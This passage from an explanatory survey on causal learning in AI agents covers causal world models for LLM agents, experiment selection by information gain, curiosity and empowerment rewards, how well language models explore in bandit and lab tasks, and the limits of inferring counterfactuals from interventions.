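The games don't test whether an agent can handle hidden confounders, because it chooses its moves based only on what it has seen in the game. The score also doesn't show whether the agent knows how the parts of a game affect one another or only which moves lead to success. As with the Sokoban agent, researchers could test this by changing one rule and measuring how much the agent has to relearn.

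The result also depends on the software around the model, since GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost 30 points from the adapted setup. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) notes that purpose-built setups do well on the public games. If a designer builds in a routine for forming and testing hypotheses, the designer has supplied part of the method of discovery. That study also recorded people's actions and spoken thoughts as they played. Comparing the spoken thoughts with models' written reasoning could show whether people and models form similar hypotheses about the same game.

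### Does an explicit causal model help?

If agents struggle to work out causal structure, designers could give them an explicit causal model. Song and Cai (2027) tried this in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, using agents whose work involves several connected parts, such as payment and delivery in an online shop. Their system, CausalCompose, looks for actions in one part that lead to changes in another and records these links in a causal graph. Before each action, it checks that the prerequisites are in place, predicts the consequences and revises the action if something conflicts. They prove that the system will find every true link given enough trials, but the proof doesn't limit the number of false links it may also record.

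The table gives success rates on household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home, and on customer-service tasks in τ-bench.

| What the agent had | ALFWorld | τ-bench: shop | τ-bench: airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| A model of past sequences | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| The true causal graph | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| CausalCompose | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

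Agents evidently need help applying a causal model as well as finding one. In ALFWorld, an agent with the true causal graph solved only one more of 134 tasks than an agent with no world model. In a separate test on τ-bench, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of agents with the true graph from 45 to 75 percent without changing the graph. With a graph that the system had discovered itself, the rate rose from 45 to 60 percent.

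Song and Cai advise readers to treat most of these comparisons as diagnostic rather than as precise rankings. Several of the τ-bench scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so some of the differences may amount to only a few tasks. They also don't name the language model they used, so it is unclear whether a current model would benefit as much. Their simulations give clearer evidence of when causal structure matters. As they made a hidden common cause stronger, the average squared error of the model of past sequences grew from 0.04 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.04.

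Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* that language models should not supply any of the arrows in a causal graph. They say it is difficult to tell whether an arrow proposed by a model reflects the data, the training text, the wording of the prompt or an invented explanation. They would have agents prepare data and explain results, and leave discovery to established algorithms with stated assumptions. Their concern is greatest for observational data, which may fit several graphs equally well. If an agent records what it changed and what happened next, other people can check a proposed arrow by repeating the experiment.

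## How should an agent choose its experiments, and does curiosity help?

An agent that can run only a few experiments should choose the ones most likely to rule out wrong explanations. Language-model agents often choose badly or, as in CausaLab, stop experimenting too soon. A learner that can list every possible explanation can calculate which experiment is best. When there are too many to list, designers use substitutes for this calculation, including several kinds of artificial curiosity.

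### Expected information gain

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If an agent gives each causal hypothesis G a probability P(G), its entropy is H(G) = −Σ P(G) · log2 P(G), which equals log2(n) for n equally likely hypotheses. The *expected information gain* of an experiment e is the entropy now minus the average entropy after seeing the result, o:

EIG(e) = H(G) − Σ_o P(o | e) · H(G | o, e)

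Suppose X and Y correlate, and three explanations are equally likely: X causes Y, Y causes X, or a hidden common cause affects both. The initial entropy is log2(3), or 1.58 bits. The agent randomises X often enough to be sure whether Y responds. With probability 1/3 it does, so X causes Y and no uncertainty remains. With probability 2/3 it doesn't, which leaves two equally likely explanations, or 1 bit. The expected gain is

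1.58 − (1/3 · 0 + 2/3 · 1) = 0.92 bits

If Y didn't respond, randomising Y settles the question. The agent therefore needs one experiment a third of the time and two otherwise, or 5/3 on average. It would learn nothing from further observation, or from setting X and Y at the same time, which cuts every link between them. A single trial gives much less information than a full experiment. If Y copies X whenever X is the cause, one trial of do(X=1) has an expected gain of only 0.25 bits, because Y would equal 1 in half of trials even if X were not the cause.

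This calculation soon becomes impossible, because the number of causal graphs grows from 25 on three variables to 29,281 on five and about 4 × 10^18 on ten. The agent must also consider how strong each link is and average over every possible result of every experiment. Methods for *active causal discovery* therefore keep a sample of plausible graphs, simulate experiments on them, run the experiment with the highest estimated gain, and update the sample. Even so, *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) describes tracking the possible graphs as intractable beyond about twenty variables.

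Choosing one experiment at a time can also be short-sighted. In an earlier example, a button turned on a motor and a lamp, and the question was whether the motor powered the lamp. The agent can find out only by removing the bulb and then pressing the button. A rule that looks one step ahead scores each action zero, because neither reveals anything on its own. For some measures of progress, researchers have proved that one-step choices achieve at least 63 percent of what the best set of interventions would. That guarantee doesn't apply here, because the proof requires each intervention to add less as others accumulate, and pressing the button adds more once the bulb is out.

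### Training a policy to experiment

Cooper and Velasquez's system, ACE, trains a small language model to choose interventions. The researchers supply the causal graph, so the task is to learn the equation for each variable and not to find the arrows. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The language model reads the graph, the learner's current errors and the recent interventions, then proposes four new ones.
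2. The program tries each proposal on a copy of the learner and scores it, mainly by how much it reduces the learner's prediction error.
3. The program carries out the best proposal and trains the language model to prefer it to the worst one.

The training uses only the ranking of the proposals because the size of the improvements shrinks about 500-fold as the learner gets better.

With five variables, ACE reached a median total error of 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a method that maximises estimated information gain and 2.21 for random interventions. It made 99.8 percent of its interventions on X1 and X2, which both affect X3. This is sensible because X2 normally depends almost entirely on X1, so their effects on X3 are hard to separate without intervening. With 30 variables, ACE's best error averaged 1.95, compared with 5.80 for random interventions. However, there were only three training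 runs, and the average error had risen to 4.13 by the end of training.

The comparison counts only the interventions in step 3. Step 2 also takes data from the true system, so in a laboratory each step of training would require extra experiments. Cooper and Velasquez reply that the information-gain method also compares many candidates, but that method simulates them. The extra data alone don't explain ACE's success, since random proposals scored the same way gave an error of 2.10. ACE doesn't need step 2 after training, so it suits systems where a designer can easily run the extra training experiments first.

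### Rewarding surprise

Most reinforcement learning agents don't have a list of causal hypotheses. To make them explore, designers often add an *intrinsic reward* to the reward for the task:

r = r_task + β · r_intrinsic

The weight β sets how much task reward the agent will give up to explore. Kosoy and colleagues point out that these bonuses typically reward new or surprising experiences, and that the resulting agents don't form causal hypotheses or plan interventions to test them.

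In 2017, Pathak and colleagues introduced a bonus for prediction error, the squared difference between what the agent predicts and a summary of what it then sees. This encourages the agent to try actions whose effects it doesn't know. It also attracts the agent to pure noise, which Hou, An and Du call the noisy-TV problem in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025). Suppose a pixel on a television is 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability. Even the best prediction, 0.5, always has a squared error of 0.25. A button that reliably lights a lamp earns no bonus once the agent has learned its effect, so the agent leaves the button to watch the television.

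*Ensemble disagreement* avoids part of this problem. The agent trains several models and earns a bonus where their predictions differ. With enough data, all the models predict 0.5 for the static and the bonus disappears, but this can take a long time. *Learning progress* rewards the reduction in prediction error since the model's last update, so static earns no bonus because its error doesn't fall. Hou and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the noise, their version of this bonus is zero exactly when the agent gains no information about its predictive model. In a noisy 3D maze, their agent explored more places than agents using earlier bonuses.

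But an agent can learn to predict what comes next without learning causes. A film on a loop offers plenty of learning progress, although nothing the agent does affects it. These bonuses can also fail to lead the agent to a decisive experiment. In the earlier example of two switches, each one lit the lamp when pressed alone. If all the agent's models predict that pressing both will light it too, a bonus for disagreement gives the agent no reason to try the one combination that would settle the rule. Prediction error and learning progress would reward this test only after the agent had tried it for some other reason.

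*Causal Curiosity* (Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2020) trains agents to look for hidden causes more directly. An agent repeats the same movements in environments that differ in some hidden factor, such as the weight of a block, and earns a reward when the results fall into two distinct groups. Because the movements are the same each time, differences in the results must come from the environments or from chance. The agents learned to lift blocks to sort them by weight, using about 2.5 times less data than conventional planners trained with supervision.

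This method can find a hidden factor that varies between environments, but not one that is the same in all of them. It also doesn't show how the factors affect one another. In a noisy environment, a random event with two outcomes, such as a coin toss, would also split the environments into two distinct groups, so the agent would have to repeat its movements to check that each environment stayed in the same group.

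### Empowerment

*Empowerment* rewards control instead of surprise. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action, a, can carry about the next state, s′:

E(s) = max over p(a) of Σ_{a,s′} p(a) · p(s′ | s, a) · log2[ p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s) ]

Here p(s′ | s) is the probability of the next state averaged over the agent's actions. An ordinary light switch gives 1 bit of empowerment, and a dimmer with eight reliable settings gives 3 bits. A dial that sets the brightness at random gives 0 bits, as does a television that shows static whatever the agent does.

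Gopnik (2024), in *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment*, argues that seeking empowerment amounts to learning causes. Pearl's models assume that X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. These are the relations an agent can use to control things, so a better causal model gives an agent more control, and an agent that seeks more control will discover causal relations. It can do this without searching through all possible graphs, although calculating empowerment exactly is also difficult.

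The argument is stronger in one direction than in the other. More causal knowledge usually does bring more control, but an agent can gain control without settling the causal structure, and can settle some of the structure without gaining control:

- The button that starts the motor and the lamp gives the same control whether or not the motor powers the lamp.
- Finding that Y doesn't respond to X leaves two of the three explanations above, a gain of 0.58 bits, but gives the agent no new way to control anything.
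- A treatment that raises the chance of recovery from 50 to 60 percent provides less than 0.01 bits of empowerment, though discovering it could save many lives.

Yiu, Allen and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of the argument, *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), that the link is not "entirely captured in the formalisms". Empowerment is usually a property of the state an agent is in, so an agent can increase it by moving somewhere with more options, without improving its model. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) alternates between causal learning and empowerment. The agent learns a causal structure from its data, explores to maximise empowerment according to that structure, and uses the new data to correct it. The agent therefore uses empowerment to choose which data to collect, but still learns the structure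 by fitting the data.

Experiments with people give the argument some support. In Dai and Gopnik (2025), *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, adults combined coloured objects to discover a hidden rule. Those whose choices scored higher on empowerment were better at predicting new combinations later, while novelty and variety made no clear difference. But all three measures together barely improved the prediction of who would succeed (p = 0.084). In a second experiment, with a noisy blicket detector and a known set of possible explanations, expected information gain and empowerment both predicted success, and variety again didn't. Participants chose their own strategies in both experiments, so good learners may have just found the useful actions sooner.

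Yiu and colleagues showed children and adults three machines that made stars. One always made stars of the same size, one made stars of random sizes, and one made stars whose size depended reliably on the slot. When asked to make a star of a new size, 81 percent of adults and 46 percent of children chose correctly, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Because the participants had watched a narrator operate the machines, the experiment tests whether people can recognise and use control, not whether seeking control helps them discover causes.

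### How well do language models explore?

Researchers often test exploration with bandit problems. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave models five buttons, one of which paid out 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 permanently stopped choosing the best button early in more than 60 percent of runs. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's results and room to reason.

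The failures resembled those of a greedy rule, which tries each button once and then always chooses the one with the highest average payout. If the best button fails on its first try and another pays out, which happens about 35 percent of the time, the rule never tries the best button again.

Language models improved in 2025, but mainly on simple problems. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest model tested, with 27 billion parameters, tried only 45 percent of 20 options in 50 steps. Reinforcement learning made such models explore more, though still not as well as they could. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models which reason before answering explored much as people did when there were two options with fixed average payouts, but less effectively than people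 when there were four options whose payouts drifted over time.

The names of the options can also mislead a language model. In *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite matched a standard algorithm when the names were meaningless, with a regret of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing task where the names suggested the wrong choice. The payouts had no noise, so trying each of the three options once would have revealed the best one. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports that agents who could give work to either of two other agents settled on one within a few rounds, often the worse one.

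Short-term reward doesn't explain all of this. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which one of four buttons showed red 90 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. Sampling earned nothing, and only the final answer counted. Several models drew conclusions from their samples at least as well as people did, but every model was worse at choosing which buttons to sample. Longer reasoning reduced the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but those from poor sampling by only 3.0.

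Newer models have shown similar weaknesses in simulated laboratories. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) allowed models 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates. The candidates came from either an artificial landscape or scrambled data on a real protein, GB1. The highest possible score was 8.76.

| | Repeats, artificial | Final pick, artificial | Final pick, protein |
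|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 4.90 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 6.09 |

Opus spent most of its measurements repeating earlier ones, while Gemini often relied on a single reading. Karim and Keon gave a list of untried candidates to Opus and two other models that repeated too much. All three then repeated less, so part of the problem was coming up with something new to try. The scripted rule had an advantage because the researchers chose its number of repeats after seeing which number worked best.

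In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models mentioned exploration in 92 percent of their written reasoning but mostly proposed experiments close to those already in the prompt. Removing the earlier results from the prompt made the models explore more. None of the model set-ups decisively beat the average statistical method across the seven datasets. These tests predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, whose scores on ARC-AGI-3 required efficient exploration.

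### Why an agent may stop before it knows the causes

An agent that maximises reward has a reason to stop experimenting once it has a good enough policy. Gopnik describes a conflict in bandit problems between taking the sure reward of a familiar option and trying an unknown one to get more information. The conflict is stronger when the agent is trying to learn causal structure, because it may already have the best policy without knowing why it works.

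Take the earlier example of yeast in a broth with two additives, and suppose each batch earns 10 points, minus 0.1 for the cost of additive A. The agent thinks A is equally likely to be essential or useless. If it leaves A out and A is essential, the batch earns only 4 points. The test would give the agent a full bit of information, but on average it loses 2.9 points on that batch and saves 0.05 points on each later one. With n batches still to come, the value of the test is

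0.05n − 2.9

so it pays only if more than 58 batches will follow. If A were free, the test would never pay.

A risk of irreversible harm can make a test not worth running, however many batches remain. If leaving A out also had a 1 percent chance of killing the only yeast culture, the expected loss would be about 0.1 points for every later batch, twice the expected saving.

An intrinsic reward can change the agent's decision, but it may also make the agent reckless. With 20 batches left and no danger to the culture, a bonus of 2 points per bit would lead the agent to run the test. A bonus of 4 points per bit would lead it to run the test even if it might kill the culture. Empowerment would discourage that risk, since a dead culture doesn't respond to anything, but it could also discourage useful destructive tests, such as crashing a car to see how it breaks. Testing a small sample of the yeast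 would take fewer resources and be safer, but nobody can set aside a sample of a patient or an economy in the same way.

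## Is interventional experience enough for counterfactual reasoning?

Interventional experience is not enough in general, because two systems can respond identically to every experiment and still differ in what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose a system has a switch, a lamp and a hidden fair coin that is tossed afresh on every trial. In model A, the lamp comes on only when the coin lands heads, whatever the switch's position. In model B, the lamp matches the switch when the coin lands heads and does the opposite when it lands tails.

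| Switch and coin | Y in model A | Y in model B |
|---|---|---|
| X=1, heads | 1 | 1 |
| X=1, tails | 0 | 0 |
| X=0, heads | 1 | 0 |
| X=0, tails | 0 | 1 |

In both models, the lamp comes on half the time whichever way someone sets the switch. Suppose that on one trial X was 1 and Y was 1, so the coin must have landed heads. Had X been 0, Y would still have been 1 in model A but 0 in model B. An agent could press the switch a million times without finding out which model is right. The causal hierarchy theorem predicts this kind of gap between intervention and counterfactuals.

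The gap reflects a real difference in mechanism. The forum post *Causal graphs and counterfactuals* uses a similar pair of models and points out that an engineer could build either one, or any mixture of the two. An agent that sees only the switch and the lamp can't tell which was built, though someone who opened the box and traced the wires could.

### Abduction, action and prediction

Computing a counterfactual from a structural causal model takes the three steps described earlier, usually called *abduction* (working out the hidden factors in the particular case), *action* (changing X) and *prediction* (recomputing Y with the same hidden factors).

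If e is what happened, u stands for the hidden factors, and Y_x is the value Y would take if someone set X to x, then

P(Y_x = y | e) = Σ_u P(u | e) · [1 if Y_x(u) = y, otherwise 0]

Predicting the result of an ordinary intervention skips abduction and uses P(u), the probabilities of the hidden factors before anything happened. In the lamp example, abduction gives heads in both models. The models differ at the prediction step because they contain different equations for Y, and no experiment on X shows which equation is right.

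### What a trial can say about necessity

Experiments can still limit the possible answers. Suppose that in a large randomised trial, 70 percent of treated patients recover and 40 percent of untreated ones do. In *Comment*, a reply to a critic of counterfactuals, Pearl notes that with two treatments and two outcomes, a case can respond in only four ways. The trial fixes the two recovery rates, which leaves a range of possible mixtures of these four responses. These are the two extremes.

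| Type of patient | If treatment never harms | If it harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 40% | 10% |
| Recovers only if treated | 30% | 60% |
| Recovers only if untreated | 0% | 30% |
| Recovers in neither case | 30% | 0% |

The share who recover only if treated is the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, or PNS. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved that

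max[0, P(Y₁=1) − P(Y₀=1)] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(Y₁=1), P(Y₀=0)]

where Y₁ is the outcome with treatment and Y₀ the outcome without it. Here PNS lies between 0.3 and 0.6. A larger trial would not narrow this range, since both columns of the table fit the results perfectly.

A patient who was treated and recovered may want to know whether the treatment was necessary. The probability that it was necessary is PNS divided by 0.7, so it lies between 43 and 86 percent. Courts face the same question about harmful exposures, and have often required that exposure at least double the risk of illness. Tian and Pearl show that, without confounding, more than doubling the risk guarantees that the exposure was more likely than not to have been necessary. But the rule is conservative, since an exposure that raised the risk from 40 to 70 percent would fail it even though the probability of necessity could be as high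 as 86 percent.

Dawid and Senn (2023) point out in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that the range shrinks to a single value if the outcome of one option is certain. For example, if nobody recovers without treatment, then every treated patient who recovers needed the treatment. They consider such cases very unusual in medicine, but such cases are common among switches and software.

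### Assumptions that close the gap

If treatment never harms anyone, an assumption called *monotonicity*, then PNS is exactly 0.3, the difference between the two recovery rates. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) classifies a similar "no harm" condition as an assumption rather than a possible experiment, because no trial can measure the quantity that the condition sets to zero. But data can sometimes refute monotonicity. If 90 percent of patients recover when they choose for themselves, but only 70 percent when everyone is treated, the treatment must harm some of those who would have avoided it.

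For numerical outcomes, a common assumption is *additive noise*, Y = f(X) + U, where U is whatever besides X affects the outcome Y. Suppose blood pressure averages 125 in the treated group of a trial and 135 in the untreated group. A treated patient measures 130, which is 5 above average. If the noise is additive, the same patient would have measured 140 without treatment, 5 above the untreated average.

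Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, state a more general condition. Suppose y = T(f(x), u), and that anyone who knows x and y can invert T to recover u. Then the outcome under a different value x′ is

y′ = T(f(x′), T⁻¹(f(x), y))

This covers additive noise, noise that multiplies the outcome, and several other forms. But using the formula requires knowing T, and experiments may not reveal it. Suppose the noise is bell-shaped with mean zero, and treatment reverses its sign, so that blood pressure is 135 + U without treatment and 125 − U with it. The trial results would be the same as before. But the treated patient who measured 130 would now have U = −5, and without treatment would have measured 130 instead of 140. Both blood pressure mechanisms are invertible, and so are the two lamps.

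The reversal is impossible if we also assume that a higher U always means higher blood pressure, with or without treatment. Each patient then has the same rank in both groups, so the trial determines the counterfactual. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) also separates experimental evidence from assumptions. In its method, experiments constrain the model's predictions about interventions, while the analyst chooses how to link one individual's outcomes across different interventions. The paper describes this choice as "arbitrary and unfalsifiable".

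### A transformer that learned the three steps

Miller and colleagues tested whether neural networks could learn to compute counterfactuals in context. Each prompt contained up to 50 pairs of numbers generated by y = βx + u, with the same β throughout the prompt and new noise for each pair. The prompt then specified one pair and a new value of x, and the network had to predict what y would have been, which required estimating β from the other pairs.

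They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 200,000 batches of 64 prompts. Always guessing the average answer would give a mean squared error of 169. Given enough pairs, the transformer's error came close to the lowest possible. Recurrent networks also learned the task but needed more pairs to do well. A version without attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, never did better than guessing the average. Training also required prompts that covered roughly ten or more values of the parameter that governed β and the noise.

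The researchers then tried three other invertible mechanisms, including one where the noise multiplied the outcome. An eight-layer transformer's error was 1 to 6 percent of the error from guessing. In a preliminary test on simulated populations of predators and prey, networks also learned to predict how the populations would have changed over time from a different starting point if the random disturbances had been the same.

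These questions had definite answers because the noise was invertible and nothing confounded x and y within a prompt. The training program also supplied the correct counterfactual answers, which no real record contains. If the program had instead used a rule that reversed the noise, as in the blood pressure example, the network could have learned different answers from pairs that looked the same. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's transformer was also given worked counterfactual answers, though for different causal models from those in its test. Both experiments show that a network can learn to carry out abduction, action and prediction, but not that it could learn from interventions which mechanism to assume.

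### Counterfactuals that an agent can measure

An agent can measure some counterfactual quantities directly. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) generalises the remedy from the casino example, where the experimenter recorded which machine a gambler was about to play before assigning one at random. An ordinary randomised trial does not record the choice that a person would have made.

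Recording intentions can narrow the range for PNS. Suppose the researchers in the drug trial ask patients, before randomising them, what they would choose, and half say they would choose treatment.

| Patient's intention | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Would choose treatment | 100% | 0% |
| Would refuse it | 40% | 80% |

The averages are still 70 and 40 percent. But everyone who would choose treatment would recover only with it, as would between 0 and 20 percent of those who would refuse it. PNS therefore lies between 0.5 and 0.6, and treatment harms at least 20 percent of all patients.

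Raghavan and Bareinboim also describe experiments that change what one part of a system perceives and leave the rest alone. In their example, a college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another for scholarships. An auditor can send both models the same application, with a name that suggests one race to the first model and a different race to the second. This measures how the same applicant would fare if the two models perceived different races. Of 1,000 simulated classifiers trained to satisfy fairness measures based on ordinary interventions, nearly half still discriminated by more than 5 percent on this counterfactual measure. Classifiers trained on the counterfactual measure almost always met the standard.

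The main limit is that a patient, applicant or trial can go through each causal process only once. Raghavan and Bareinboim proved that, even with the most flexible experiments of this kind, an agent can't sample a quantity that requires the same variable under two conditions. So no experiment can record one patient's outcome both with and without treatment, or distinguish the two lamps. Their method also requires a causal graph and a way to intercept the choice or the perception.

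Measuring these quantities can improve decisions. In another invented example, a social media user wants to stay within a daily time limit, and the platform exploits her moods. She succeeds 65 percent of the time if she uses whichever device she feels inclined to use, her phone or her computer, and 70 percent if she picks one at random. If she notes her inclination and learns which device works best for each inclination, she succeeds 75 percent of the time. If she also logs in on a random device first to see which adverts appear, she succeeds 80 percent of the time.

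It is debatable whether such experiments go beyond intervention. Dawid and Senn treat a patient's intention as an ordinary characteristic, like age, that doctors can record before treatment. On this view, the table above contains interventional probabilities for two kinds of patient. Raghavan and Bareinboim reject this view for the social media example. They report that an algorithm that used the inclination and the adverts only as context did much worse.

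### Choosing without counterfactuals

An agent needs only interventional knowledge to choose the action with the best expected outcome. If 70 percent of patients recover with treatment and 40 percent without it, and the agent knows nothing else about them, treating everyone leads to the most recoveries. PNS, the share of patients who benefit from treatment, could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, but this doesn't affect the choice because it always exceeds the share who are harmed by 30 percentage points.

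Pearl and Scott Mueller have argued that decision-makers should also consider who benefits and who is harmed. Suppose harming a patient counts k times as much as helping one, and h is the share of patients harmed. The value of treating everyone is then

(0.3 + h) − k·h = 0.3 − (k − 1)·h

If k is 3 and h is 0.3, the value is −0.3, so this rule would withhold the treatment, and 30 fewer patients in every 100 would recover as a result. Dawid and Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided" for this reason. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) is milder. It calls the choice of what to value highly subjective, but warns that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under the counterfactual rule. Someone who thinks a doctor's first duty is to do no harm might accept the extra deaths. For them, the best decision depends on a quantity the trial doesn't identify.

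Mueller and Pearl also claimed that only a counterfactual analysis would detect the harm in one of their examples. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) replies that they had given the counterfactual analysis extra information, and proves that under their minimal assumptions the two approaches always agree about harm if both use the same data. In the trial with recorded intentions, for example, treatment reduces recovery from 80 to 40 percent among patients who would refuse it, and a doctor can see this harm without classifying any individual.

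Counterfactuals can also help an agent learn more from each episode. Some reinforcement learning methods try several actions in the same situation and compare the rewards. *Look Back* (2026) instead trains a model to predict what other actions would have led to in an episode that has already happened. In a simple bandit problem, this cut interactions with the environment by three quarters and gave the best result. The advantage of counterfactual models over ordinary ones grew as the environment became noisier, since a counterfactual model can reuse the noise from the real episode instead of predicting it. But training that compares average rewards needs the predicted results to be right only on average. Either column of the table of patient types would give the same average benefit, so successful training doesn't show that the model is right about individual cases.

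### Was it the aspirin?

Blame and explanation concern individual cases. The statistician Philip Dawid distinguished the question of whether an aspirin will help my headache from the question of whether my headache went away because I took one. Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, objected that nobody can observe what would have happened under a different treatment. He held that two models should lead to the same conclusions if no observation could distinguish them. The two lamps violate that rule because they imply opposite answers about what would have happened.

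Dawid accepts some counterfactual questions. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) argue that finding the cause of a past event requires counterfactuals, but predicting what a cause will do does not. Answers about past causes remain partly arbitrary, although knowing more about the problem can reduce this. Dawid is harsher about Pearl's work on treatment decisions, and in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) he described its counterfactual analysis as "utterly meaningless".

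Pearl replied in 2000 that counterfactuals are implicit predictions. If aspirin cured someone's last headache, it should be more likely than average to help with their next one, and researchers can test this by following the same people over time. The test works only if whatever made the aspirin work persists. If the hidden coin in the lamp stayed as it was after the first trial, an agent could set X to 0 on the next trial and see whether the lamp stayed on. If the coin is tossed again for each trial, the next trial provides no information about the last one.

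Pearl also argued that if a conclusion depends on an assumption and has practical consequences, those consequences will test the assumption. This is a good argument for repeated decisions but a weaker one for blame. A court may order a company to pay damages because its product probably caused one person's illness. The order has serious consequences, but what happens afterwards may never show whether the person would have stayed healthy without the product.

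Explaining what an AI agent did raises the same problem. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent in a text game that meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. They ask what the agent would have done if it had met a lion instead, and option 2 had been to face the lion. Earlier methods carry over the randomness behind the choice of the symbol "2", which makes facing the lion more likely. Pona and colleagues carry over the caution behind the choice, which makes facing the lion less likely. They prove that their answers, averaged over the hidden randomness, match the agent's ordinary behaviour in the new scene. The earlier methods have this property too, so watching the agent play more games can't show which answer is right.

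If an agent acts in a simulator, a researcher can test a counterfactual by experiment, restoring the saved state, reusing the same random numbers and changing only the action. For the two lamps, a single rerun with the switch off would be enough. A researcher can't do this with a patient, or with a robot that has knocked over a cup. A simulation of the robot's accident would only be as reliable as its assumptions about everything the robot's sensors missed.
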